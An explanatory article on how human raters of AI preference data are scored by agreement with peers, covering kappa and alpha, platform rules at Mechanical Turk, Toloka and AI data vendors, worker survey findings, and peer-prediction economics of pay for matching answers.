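# Paying and keeping AI data raters by how often they agree with each other

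## How a rater is scored against other raters

A rater is a person paid to judge data or AI outputs, for example by saying what a photograph shows, whether a comment is abusive, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Companies that build AI systems buy these judgments in bulk, often from outside suppliers. Suppliers commonly try to tell good work from careless work by giving several raters the same items and measuring how often each rater's answers match the others'. This score can affect a rater's pay, which tasks they get, and whether they keep the job. Economists have separately developed payment rules, known as peer prediction, that also score raters against one another but don't simply pay them to match.

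### From a prompt to a stored preference

Much of this work consists of preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two AI responses to one prompt and says which is better. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on training language models with human feedback, describes the usual process. The model in training, or a closely related one, writes both responses, and the rater marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only the prompt, the "chosen" response and the "rejected" one.

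As Lambert points out, "chosen" only means better than the alternative on the screen, and both responses may be wrong.

Developers use many thousands of these records to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the most common design, the predicted probability that response A beats response B depends only on the gap between their two numbers:

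P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two responses equal numbers, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. A gap of 2 gives the response with the higher number about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model to give the raters' actual choices the highest possible probability. The developers then train the AI system to write responses that earn high numbers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that the standard procedure fits the reward model to pooled judgments, so a hasty choice counts as much as a careful one unless someone has filtered the raters beforehand.

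### Counting agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. Suppose two raters, Ines and Omar, judge the same 100 comparisons:

| | Omar chose A | Omar chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines chose A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ines chose B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 40 = 80 comparisons, or 80%. Two people tossing coins would have agreed on about half, though, and Cohen's kappa (κ) is an attempt to take that out. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, give the formula:

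κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Ines and Omar each chose A half the time, so by chance they would both choose A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both choose B in another 25%. That makes p_e 0.5 and κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

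Now change the material so that A is nearly always the better response, perhaps because A always comes from a newer model:

| | Omar chose A | Omar chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines chose A | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| Ines chose B | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Raw agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement has risen to 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.789, so κ falls to about 0.05. Of the twelve comparisons where Ines chose B, Omar also chose B on two. He would have matched her on one or two if he had picked B at random 12% of the time, so the table gives almost no evidence that they recognise the same exceptions. If those two comparisons moved to the top left cell, raw agreement would stay at 80% but κ would drop to −0.11.

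Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives a more extreme case. The task was to find gene-renaming passages, which made up about 200 of some 19,000 words. Two people who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

When one answer is much more common than the other, a low kappa doesn't always mean the raters are unreliable. Statisticians have disagreed for decades about how to define chance agreement, and the choice of coefficient largely determines how reliable raters appear. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators judged whether answers were complete and said yes only 11.8% of the time. Their κ was 0.411, which at those proportions corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 88%. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846 for the same answers.

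The problem is milder for preference comparisons if the software shuffles which response appears as A. Each answer then turns up about half the time, and κ is close to 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement. When the same annotators picked winners, pairs of them agreed in 72.1% of cases, which gives a κ of about 0.44. The reported figure was 0.421, calculated with a version of κ for larger groups.

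Krippendorff's alpha (α) works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, which for α is estimated from all raters' pooled answers. α works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can count small disagreements on a rating scale as less serious than large ones. Using α makes no real difference for Ines and Omar, whose score is 0.60 on the first table and 0.06 on the second.

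According to Artstein, computational linguists have mostly settled on 0.8 as the threshold for reliable data, with somewhat lower values acceptable in some circumstances. Preference data usually fall well below that. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found an α of 0.25 when new annotators judged items from a published set of comparisons, and their picks matched the original labels 59% of the time. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of responses from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Two people judged each pair, with "no preference" as a third option. They gave the same answer 59% of the time, compared with about 36% expected by chance, and α was 0.40. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions vague, so a commercial project with detailed rules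 might get higher agreement. Still, two conscientious people often disagree about which of two responses is better, and suppliers compute individual raters' scores from such judgments.

### From the instructions to the person

These coefficients were designed to test labeling instructions, not to grade individual raters. In the textbook use Artstein describes, a project team writes instructions, has several people apply them independently to a sample, measures agreement, and rewrites the instructions if agreement is low. Once agreement is high enough, a single person can label each remaining item. The theory even assumes that raters are interchangeable, and Krippendorff built into α the requirement that the written manual contain everything a rater needs to know. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) write in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that "agreement metrics do not differentiate annotators".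 If two people disagree, the coefficient doesn't show which of them is more accurate.

To turn the statistic into a score for one rater, a manager averages that rater's agreement with each of the others. In a survey of recommended practice, Klie and colleagues describe how a manager compares one annotator's submissions with everyone else's and uses the agreement, or the deviation from the majority vote, to estimate performance. They say the manager can then retrain the annotator, return the work to be redone, or remove the person from the workforce, and can give those who do well extra money or more demanding tasks.

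The simplest such score is the match rate, the share of a rater's answers that match those of peers or of the majority on the same items. Suppliers can calculate it in several ways. Suppose Ines and two colleagues judge 100 comparisons. All three agree on 70, she sides with one colleague on 20, and both colleagues disagree with her on 10. She is with the majority on 90 of 100, so her match rate is 90%. If the supplier instead averages her agreement with each colleague, the 20 split items count as half and her rate is 80%. If it excludes her own vote from the majority, her colleagues tie on those 20 items, so the supplier has to drop them and her rate is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. A supplier with a cut-off at 85% would keep her under the first and third methods but not the second.

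Dataset builders have scored raters against each other in several ways. *NRC-GAMMA* (2021), a paper on a collection of gas meter photographs, counted an answer as unacceptable if it differed from the majority reading by more than one step. Annotators were "high quality" if fewer than 20% of their answers were unacceptable and "low quality" if more than 50% were. A tenth of the workforce was in the low-quality group. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* instead measured each annotator's distance from the group.

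In that 2013 study, people marked features in images, and the researchers measured the average distance between each person's marks and everyone else's. They counted anyone whose distance was more than one standard deviation above the average as an outlier. This kind of cut-off depends on the group's own distances, so if those follow a bell curve, about one person in six will lie beyond it, however good or bad the group is.

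Agreement scores used in practice often leave out the correction for chance. HumanSignal, which makes the annotation software Label Studio, explains in *Task agreement and how it is calculated* that its exact-matching rule scores two identical choices as 1 and two different choices as 0. The average of those scores is plain percent agreement. On the lopsided table above, Omar could have answered A every time without reading anything and matched Ines on 88 comparisons instead of 80, but his κ would have been zero.

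Artstein discusses five annotators who judged computer-generated text. One of them, annotator E, disagreed with the other four more than they disagreed among themselves. Artstein says this makes E worth investigating but does not make E a worse annotator. He also cites a study in which people read hedged phrases from medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia", and estimated how likely the writer thought the condition was. Those with medical training gave higher estimates than those without, so a lone doctor in a group of lay raters would have had a poor match rate. Yet Artstein thinks the trained readers were probably closer to what the writers meant, since doctors write these records for other doctors.

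### Four yardsticks under one name

When a supplier reports a rater's quality as 92%, the figure may come from a comparison with peers or from one of three other measures. HumanSignal's *Members dashboard* shows several of these measures in separate columns. "Agreement" is a person's average agreement with other annotators on shared tasks. "Acceptance score" is the share of the person's reviewed work that a reviewer accepted, including work the reviewer fixed before accepting. "GT agreement" compares the person's answers with ground truth, meaning answers the project already treats as correct.

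A reviewer's verdict is one other person's judgment, usually that of someone more senior. HumanSignal also computes a "performance score" from these verdicts. An annotation that a reviewer rejects twice and then accepts scores 33%. If the reviewer corrects the annotation, the rater gets credit in proportion to how closely the original matches the correction. A rater can therefore score well by learning one reviewer's habits.

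Gold questions are items whose answers the buyer already knows, mixed unmarked into a rater's work. Klie and colleagues note that experts often supply those answers in advance. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, an engineering post from Qure.ai, describes keeping a running average of each annotator's score on these items, with thresholds at 85 and 90 that it calls "educated guesses, not laws of nature". Scores on gold questions are the closest to what most people would mean by accuracy, at least when the expert's answer is right.

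The client usually accepts or rejects a whole delivery, not one rater's work. Lambert describes a typical contract in which data arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data* recommends a paid trial of 200 to 500 pairs before any full purchase. A supplier can't use either test to check whether a particular rater worked properly the day before.

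The four measures can easily give different results for the same answer. For example, two raters might prefer a well-laid-out response about a drug dose, while a third looks the dose up, finds it wrong, and chooses the other response. The third rater fails when compared with peers. A reviewer who also looks up the dose will accept the third rater's answer, but one who doesn't may reject it. Gold questions don't test the answer unless this item is one of them, and the client may never look at the pair.

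### Why buyers settle for peers

Most preference comparisons have no recorded right answer to check raters against. According to the manual for GATE, a toolkit for processing text, the gold standard isn't always obvious because people disagree about what is correct, and the usual solution is to compare several annotators. Label Studio says that preference labels have no ground truth. That is too strong for some comparisons, since it's possible to check whether a sum is correct or whether code runs. But no expert could look up which of two sympathetic replies to a grieving user is better, and many comparisons mix the two kinds of question.

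Even when an expert could settle which label is right, hiring one costs money. Passonneau and Carpenter collected crowdsourced labels for the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 people labeling each item, for less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators. Labeling word meanings takes only modest expertise, so the gap would probably be wider for work that needs a physician or a lawyer. Preference data are already expensive without expert checking; Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000.

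Scoring raters against each other requires no answer key or specialist, only some items that more than one rater has judged in the course of ordinary work. But having three raters judge every comparison means paying three fees for one label, so suppliers have a reason to keep the overlap small. *Tracing How Annotators Think* revisited Anthropic data in which each item had only one annotator. A small overlap makes a rater's score less reliable. A match rate of 80% on 100 shared items has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. On 25 shared items the margin is about 16 points, enough to put an ordinary rater at the top of the list one week and near the bottom the next.

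## What platforms and vendors do with agreement scores

Until last month, buyers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large online marketplace, could automatically refuse to pay a worker for disagreeing with other workers. These buyers, whom Amazon called requesters, posted small tasks that workers did for a fee. Amazon closed the marketplace permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Requesters have until 30 October to approve or reject work already submitted. The marketplace's scoring rules are still worth describing because they are far more explicit than anything in the guides of the preference-data vendors discussed below.

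### Refusing payment

A requester on Mechanical Turk could give several workers the same task, which could contain several questions. Amazon's *HIT Review Policies* describes a "plurality" policy that compared the workers' answers. An answer to a question counted as agreed if enough workers gave it, and the requester decided how many were enough. The software then gave each worker a Worker Agreement Score, which was the percentage of questions with an agreed answer on which the worker had given that answer.

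Amazon's own example has three workers describing what seems to be an item of clothing:

| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat | sweater | coat | coat |
| B | blue | blue | green | blue |
| C | large | large | large | large |
| D | Furry | fur | furr | none |
| Worker Agreement Score | 100% | 66% | 66% | |

A requester could have the software approve a worker's task at one score and reject it below another. If the requester left both blank, the software neither approved nor rejected the task. With a rejection threshold of 70%, workers 2 and 3 would each have lost their fee over a single mismatch. The software calculated the score within one task, so with three questions counted, a worker could only get 0, 33, 66 or 100%. Three questions is a much smaller sample than even the 25 shared items in the previous section. The score also didn't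 depend on whether the garment really was a coat.

Two answers matched only if they were identical, down to capital letters and punctuation. All three workers evidently meant the same thing on question D, but the software found no agreed answer and left the question out. If two of them had typed "fur" and the third "Furry", the third would have lost the point.

Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* explains that requesters had to approve work before workers could be paid. Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, who advise researchers on using the marketplace, add that a rejection lowered the worker's approval rating. Requesters could restrict tasks to people with a high rating, so a rejected worker might lose access to later work as well as the fee. Edelman et al. defend rejection as a protection against fraud, since people who submit junk will keep doing so if nobody rejects it.

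It's unclear how often requesters used peer agreement this way. Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* gives three worked examples, none of which uses agreement scores to approve or reject workers. In one, a requester includes five photos with known answers in a batch of twenty and approves workers who get at least four of the five right. The software calculates agreement only on the other fifteen, and ignores workers who failed the known ones. In another, two workers categorise a product, and if they disagree, the software offers the task to a third.

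Both of those examples set the threshold for an agreed answer at 100, evidently meaning that everyone must agree. With that setting, the Worker Agreement Score can't identify workers who disagree, because any question without a unanimous answer is excluded and every worker scores 100% on the rest. Requesters who followed the examples would have used agreement to choose the label and known answers to decide who got paid. Amazon's *Assignment Review Policies* describes a separate rule for known answers, which could also approve or reject work automatically.

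### Bans and access to work

The crowdsourcing platform Toloka has a rule that depends on peers more directly. Toloka's *Majority vote*, last updated in July 2023, explains how requesters set up the rule. They give each item to several people, say five, and choose how many matching answers count as a majority, say three. Once all five have answered, the software records whether each person's answer matched the majority. Toloka's settings label a match a "correct" response and a mismatch an "incorrect" one.

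The requester then attaches a consequence to the percentage. The software can:

- store it as a "skill", which the requester can use to decide who may enter other pools of tasks;
- suspend the person from the current pool;
- ban them from the project, or from all of that requester's projects, for a chosen number of days;
- accept everything they have done in the pool.

Only the requester can see the reason for a ban or suspension.

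One of Toloka's sample settings bans anyone who has given at least three responses and matched the majority on fewer than 65% of them, counting up to ten responses. Suppose a careful rater matches the majority 80% of the time on average. That rater has about a 10% chance of matching on at most one of the first three items and being banned. On ten items, the chance of failing is about 12%, because six matches are too few. On the same ten items, Toloka's other sample setting, a 30-day ban for matching on fewer than 40%, would ban this rater only about once in a thousand times.

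Toloka tells requesters not to use majority vote when a task has no correct answer, and gives "Which image do you like best?" as an example. Many preference comparisons resemble that question. Toloka's majority-vote rule is therefore good evidence that a platform has banned people based on how often they agreed with their peers, but weak evidence about how anyone treats raters who compare chatbot responses.

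The same Toloka guide also warns that skill scores based on agreement are unreliable for a task in which people choose at least three of twenty categories or report that the image hasn't loaded. People who look at the image will rarely choose exactly the same set, so their answers seldom produce a majority. The items that get scored are mostly those where everyone answered "Not displayed", and some of those answers may come from people clicking through in a hurry.

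Majority vote is partly a fallback for requesters who can't keep adding gold questions, which Toloka calls control tasks. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* recommends making control tasks at least 1% of the work and paying more to people whose results on them show high skill. Majority vote can also set a skill, so a requester could pay the same bonus for matching peers, but the guide doesn't suggest it. In a post on catching fraud, Toloka describes combining control tasks with majority vote to save money, because paying for control tasks leaves less of the budget for new labels. Its example code for developers goes further than a ban and rejects all of a person's responses if, after at least ten, they differ significantly from the majority.

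The newer vendors are vaguer about consequences. Labelbox sells annotation software and supplies raters through a network called Alignerr. Its post *Inside the data factory* (2024) says that each person in the network has a "trust score" based on historical accuracy, consistency, completion rate and the ability to handle complex assignments. People with high scores may get the more critical or complex tasks first, and those with lower scores may get extra training or closer supervision. The post doesn't give the weights or a formula for converting the score into pay, and it doesn't say whether "consistency" means agreeing with colleagues or with one's own earlier answers. Vendors' guides typically explain in detail how to measure agreement but say almost nothing about how it affects a rater's earnings.

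According to Labelbox's *Quality analysis*, customers can click on a labeler's name to see that person's average benchmark score and average consensus score, which is based on comparison with other labelers. Customers decide what to do about a low score.

OpenAI also used agreement to decide whom to hire for InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained by the method that the company later used for ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and OpenAI compared their answers with those of its own researchers rather than those of other raters. The company set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on both tasks and also graded responses that the candidates wrote. This screening didn't produce a group that agreed more among themselves. According to the InstructGPT paper, raters who worked on the training data later agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a second group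 from the same suppliers, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time.

### Removing the outlier

In *Sourcing RLHF Preference Data That Works* (2025), OpenTrain, a marketplace for hiring raters, recommends that buyers calculate kappa across the whole pool during calibration, before production work begins, to identify outlier annotators. Buyers should then "iteratively remove outliers to see how agreement changes". The guide doesn't say whether this means leaving someone's answers out of the calculation or dropping the person from the project.

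Removing the rater who disagrees most usually raises agreement among the rest, whether or not that rater was wrong. Annotator E, from the study of computer-generated text in the previous section, would be an obvious candidate for removal. Dropping E would make the other four look more reliable without changing the accuracy of their labels.

In its guide, OpenTrain calls agreement "a diagnostic, not a goal" and warns that if buyers force high agreement on ambiguous pairs, annotators will adopt arbitrary conventions and stop expressing honest uncertainty. For production work, it recommends making 5–10% of each batch gold questions and recalibrating or removing annotators whose accuracy on them falls below a threshold, typically 80–85%. It also suggests giving each pair to at least two people and having someone else resolve disagreements. If more than a quarter of pairs need resolving, OpenTrain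 attributes this to the written criteria or the calibration.

The guide's numerical targets conflict, though. It says that if ten qualified annotators see the same pair, at least seven or eight should agree. It also sets a target kappa above 0.6 for subjective tasks and says values below 0.4 point to a problem with the criteria, not the annotators. Suppose ten raters split eight to two on every comparison, and A and B win equally often. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 29 (64%) agree. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is only about 0.29, which the guide would treat as a sign of faulty criteria even though the raters met its first target. If they split seven to three, kappa is about 0.07. To reach 0.6, they would have to split nine to one on every item.

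Labelbox's thresholds have a similar problem. The company says that percent agreement above 75–80% is generally good and that a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.67 is poor. For a balanced choice between two responses, 75–80% agreement is equivalent to an alpha of about 0.5 to 0.6, so raters whose percent agreement is good would have a poor alpha. Both preference datasets whose alphas appear in the previous section would also be poor by the alpha threshold. Labelbox mostly attributes low agreement to bad instructions, training or project management, so a manager who took that view would rewrite the guidelines before removing any raters.

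Labelbox's *how to create a quality strategy for your data labeling project* recommends consensus for subjective tasks where the buyer wants a majority vote. It adds that on truly subjective tasks the score shows how consistent the labelers are, not how good a label is. This is compatible with Toloka's advice against majority vote for such tasks. A buyer can reasonably let a vote decide which of two pictures goes into a dataset without treating the people who preferred the other picture as bad workers.

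Vendors' gold questions can also depend on peer agreement. For preference tasks, Labelbox says that one of the best ways to create an answer key is to let consensus pick a winner and then have highly trusted people verify the result. OpenTrain describes gold pairs as having "consensus-validated" answers. A gold score is independent of peer opinion only if the person verifying the answer checks it independently. If the first raters all preferred a fluent response with a wrong date, and the trusted person didn't look up the date, the mistake becomes part of the answer key, and a later rater who catches it will fail the gold question.

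*How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a health project whose annotators transcribe and translate calls to a hotline in Mozambique. The team considered scoring the annotators against each other but decided against it, mainly because there were only three. If all three misheard the same word, they would agree perfectly and the mistake would go unnoticed. Instead, the team hides three calls with trusted answers in each batch of thirty. Those answers come from the work of doctors, administrators and the project's most senior annotator. The post reports that Appen and Scale, two much larger suppliers, also test people on items with known answers.

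### Suspensions that nobody explains

Raters often can't tell what their employer is measuring. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. The union, which campaigns for better conditions in this industry, recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages describe only the respondents.

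Only 14% of the workers said their employer had made the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. Half found the metrics somewhat unclear and 36% found them very unclear. Almost a third (31%) had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. According to the report, vendors often have automated systems that flag workers who miss particular metrics and may suspend them until they are retested.

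One former worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, logged in and found their account suspended for violating community guidelines. Support sent what looked like a template reply. Three months later a manager got the account restored, and the worker concluded that an automated flag had been the only cause. That's plausible, but nothing in the worker's story connects the flag to disagreement with other raters.

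Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described a disagreement with a reviewer who lacked that expertise. The reviewer marked the expert's response down, and the expert had to appeal. Managers often preferred not to handle appeals because of the labor involved, and told people to raise their average by doing more good work instead. The score came from one reviewer rather than from agreement among peers, but the result for the expert was much the same, because a judgment that may well have been right lowered the score and there was no easy way to correct it.

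In other cases it's less clear what raters are scored against. A worker in Texas at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate Google's AI products, said the company expected 97% accuracy although its written guidance didn't cover the wide range of responses people had to rate. The worker doesn't say who or what decided whether an answer was accurate. It probably wasn't other raters' preferences, since the pairs of raters in the previous section agreed far less than 97% of the time. A rater at Telus, another contractor, said the company scores people every week on quality-control tasks but doesn't train them for the more complicated work.

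AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google used to encourage raters to skip AI-generated content that required expertise they didn't have, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Peer scoring on such items could give a specialist a low score for disagreeing with a majority of lay raters.

Speed can also affect pay. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet average estimated times, more than half said these were often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said that someone who spends ten minutes on a video with a five-minute estimate gets paid for five. A rater there who goes over the estimate to check something therefore earns less per hour, even if their match rate doesn't change.

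### Pressure to answer alike

Managers can also get raters to agree before any rating begins. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three online platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina that they call Alamo, analysing 210 instruction documents and interviewing 55 workers, managers and clients. At Alamo, the team met at the start of a project for what a quality analyst called "criteria alignment", to make sure that "we all think in the same way".

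Such a meeting makes sense. A manager at another outsourcing company, in Bulgaria, told the researchers that labeling problems came less from laziness than from people interpreting the requirements differently. A client who wants every delivery van labeled the same way needs raters to share a definition. But if a team has just settled how to label a difficult case, its members' matching labels mostly show that they remember what they decided.

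Instructions on the platforms included threats. One document said that the client valued workers' "individual opinion", but also warned that "judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". Miceli and Posada found that accuracy in such documents meant giving the answer the client believed to be true. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, described a hate speech task in which clients marked an answer wrong if they didn't find the phrase hateful. His example was a sentence about kicking out Latinos, which he said a Latin American reader would interpret differently. His disagreement was with the client, and a panel of Venezuelan raters might well have agreed with him.

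A ban could also cost these workers money they had already earned. The platforms paid workers only after their balance reached a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, and workers banned before reaching it lost their balance. Most of the workers earned about 20 dollars a week, so the loss could be several days' income.

A Guardian investigation published in September 2025 contains the clearest report of raters pressing one another to change their answers. Raters on Google projects at GlobalLogic told the newspaper that the company holds consensus meetings when two people rate the same item differently. One rater said that in practice the more domineering of the two got the other to change their answer. Google responded that its suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings are one of many aggregated data points used to measure how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect its algorithms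 or models.

That is one rater's description, and the better argument surely wins in some of these meetings. But the final record shows two people agreeing either way, and anyone who calculates agreement from it will count the second answer as support for the first. Labelbox describes a procedure that avoids this problem. Two labelers work without seeing each other's answers, software finds the discrepancies, and an expert examines both versions and decides. The original disagreement stays on record, and the labelers don't have to resolve it themselves.

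Workers also coordinate. The Venezuelan workers in Miceli and Posada's study used Facebook and WhatsApp groups to warn each other about tasks with bugs that marked good answers as mistakes. Some wrote guides in Spanish, since the instructions were usually in English or badly translated. The guides explained the categories with examples and gave advice on keeping accuracy scores high and avoiding bans. One, for a hate-speech task, opened with tips for not getting banned and the background needed to understand the task. People who learn a task from the same guide will tend to give the same answers, including where the guide is wrong.

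## What pay for matching rewards

Someone whose pay depends on matching other raters has to predict what they will answer. That's a different task from judging which response is better, although both often lead to the same choice. The economist John Maynard Keynes described newspaper competitions with much the same task in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Competitors picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. To win, they had to set aside their own taste and pick the faces that others would pick. Since the others were doing the same, they had to guess what most people would expect most people to choose.

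Keynes used the competition to explain how professional investors behave. He wrote that it isn't sensible to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. A rater faces a similar choice after looking up a drug dose and finding that the more polished response gives the wrong one.

Economists call the simplest payment rule of this kind output agreement. A rater earns a fixed amount if their answer matches a peer's on the same item, and nothing otherwise. The term comes from von Ahn and Dabbish, who built an online game in which two players saw the same picture and scored points when both typed the same word. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) reports that the game collected labels for over a hundred million images. It also notes that a player who recognises a woodcock may do better to type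 "bird", because the other player might not know the species.

The argument that output agreement rewards predictable answers, whether or not they are careful ones, has four premises:

1. A rater's pay depends only on whether the answer matches a peer's.
2. Raters prefer more pay and less work.
3. Every rater notices surface cues, such as length, formatting or a confident tone, at almost no cost. Checking whether a response is correct, for example by looking up a source or running code, takes work.
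4. When a surface cue points to the wrong response, most peers follow it anyway.

If all of this holds, a rater earns most by following the cue. How much of it holds varies by project. A requester on Mechanical Turk made pay depend on matching alone by rejecting work below a set agreement score, but many buyers also use gold questions or reviewers. Some raters check because they care about the work. The argument depends most on what peers do, since the same payment rule would reward checking if most peers checked.

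### When honest answers pay

In economic models of this problem, a rater's signal is whatever they privately learn about an item before answering, such as a quick impression or the result of looking something up. Effort is the work that produces a better signal. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) treats effort as a fixed cost of obtaining a high-quality signal. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no rater can gain by being the only one to change strategy. One payment rule can have several equilibria, including some that are useless to the buyer.

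Suppose there are two possible signals, H and L, and everyone else reports theirs honestly. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, give the condition under which a rater should do the same:

P(peer has H | rater has H) > 1/2 and P(peer has L | rater has L) > 1/2

A rater's own signal must therefore also be the best guess of a peer's. A signal can be informative, and even usually right, without meeting this condition. Suppose 10% of comments are abusive, and raters recognise 70% of those but also see abuse in 5% of the harmless ones. Each rater makes mistakes independently. A rater who thinks a comment is abusive is right 61% of the time, but a peer will also call it abusive only 45% of the time, because the comment may be harmless and peers miss 30% of real abuse. So the rater earns more by answering "not abusive" to every comment, including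 those they think are abusive.

Most impressions also come in degrees, which makes honest reporting harder to sustain. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, graders form a numerical impression of an essay and report "high" if it exceeds an announced standard. The average impression is 0, and half the variation comes from the graders' own noise. If the standard is 0.1, a grader whose impression is 0.11 should report "high". But a peer's impression will probably be closer to the average and has only about a 48% chance of exceeding 0.1, so a grader paid for matching reports "low".

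Once graders near the line do this, the effective standard rises to perhaps 0.13, then 0.16, and keeps rising until everyone reports "low" for every essay. If the standard starts below average, it falls until everyone reports "high". Only a standard exactly at the average stays where it is, and any small error starts it drifting too. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that output agreement is "entirely useless" in this example, but they found that standards in the middle can be stable for other distributions of impressions.

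When raters compare two responses, shuffling which one appears as A makes it harder for them to settle on the same letter. They can still converge on something else they all see. Frongillo and colleagues mention that graders could base their reports on an essay's first word. They describe this as a well-known problem but don't analyse it.

### What both players know

Waggoner and Chen asked what output agreement can reliably elicit, given that a player who recognises a woodcock may not say so. Their answer is common knowledge, which means facts that both players know, that both know the other knows, and so on without end. If both can always tell dogs from other animals but only one can recognise a dachshund, they can have common knowledge that an animal is a dog but not that it is a dachshund.

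Waggoner and Chen proved that under output agreement, which pays two players for matching answers, every question has an equilibrium in which both give the correct answer according to their common knowledge, and either would lose by answering differently. Output agreement can elicit more than this in favourable cases. But they also proved that no payment rule without verification can guarantee more, unless its designer assumes something about who knows what. Their proof uses the case of one well-informed player among others who learn nothing, which is roughly the position of a lone physician among lay raters. The uninformed players report the same thing whatever the truth is, so the informed player can't earn more by changing their answer to fit the facts.

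Under output agreement, two people can even give the wrong answer when both know the right one. Waggoner and Chen's example has three possible situations, with Ines and Omar standing in here for the two players:

| Situation | Probability | Right answer | What Ines learns | What Omar learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A | it is 1 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | B | it is 2 or 3 | it is 1 or 2 |
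| 3 | 25% | B | it is 2 or 3 | it is 3 |

Ines always knows the right answer. Omar knows it only in situation 3; otherwise A is slightly more likely, so he says A if he is honest. When Ines learns that the situation is 2 or 3, she knows that B is right, but there is a 58% chance that it is situation 2, where Omar will say A. She matches him more often by saying A too. She therefore says A in every situation, and once Omar works this out, he should always say A as well. They then both always say A, even though B is right 60% of the time and both of them are certain of it in situation 3.

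The players in this example know all the probabilities and reason perfectly about each other, so it doesn't predict what raters will do. The type of question also matters. If players report a number, such as a count of cells in a microscope image, and lose pay according to the squared distance between their reports, the same back-and-forth reasoning leads them to the answer based on common knowledge. But Waggoner and Chen showed that no output agreement rule guarantees this when players must name the most likely option, which is close to what raters do in a preference comparison.

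### A cue that is right nine times in ten

In a simpler example, a rater earns 1 for matching a randomly chosen peer. A surface cue points to the better response on 90% of items, and nobody can tell in advance which items have a misleading cue. Checking an item always reveals the better response and costs the rater 0.02. Each peer checks each item with probability q and otherwise follows the cue.

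On the 90% of items where the cue is right, everyone gives the same answer. On the other 10%, a rater who follows the cue matches a peer only if the peer didn't check, and a rater who checks matches only if the peer did. This gives:

Cue-follower's match rate = 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.1q

Checker's match rate = 0.9 + 0.1q

The checker's rate is higher by 0.2q − 0.1. Checking is worthwhile only if this difference exceeds the cost of 0.02, so q must be above 0.6.

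| Share of items that peers check (q) | Cue-follower's match rate | Checker's match rate | Checker's pay after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 93% | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 94% | 96% | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 98% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 0.98 |

If nobody else checks, a rater who starts checking earns 0.88 instead of 1. If everyone else checks, a rater who stops earns 0.90 instead of 0.98. So "all check" and "none check" are both equilibria. *Information Elicitation from Decentralized Crowd Without Verification* (2023) has a similar result for a two-person team, in which a member's effort can't raise their expected share of the reward unless the other member also makes an effort.

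There is also an equilibrium at q = 0.6, where the two strategies earn the same, but it isn't stable. If q drops slightly below 0.6, raters gain by checking less, which lowers q further, and if it rises slightly above, they gain by checking more. If raters respond to pay at all, a pool that starts at 50% will move toward no checking, and one that starts at 70% will move toward full checking.

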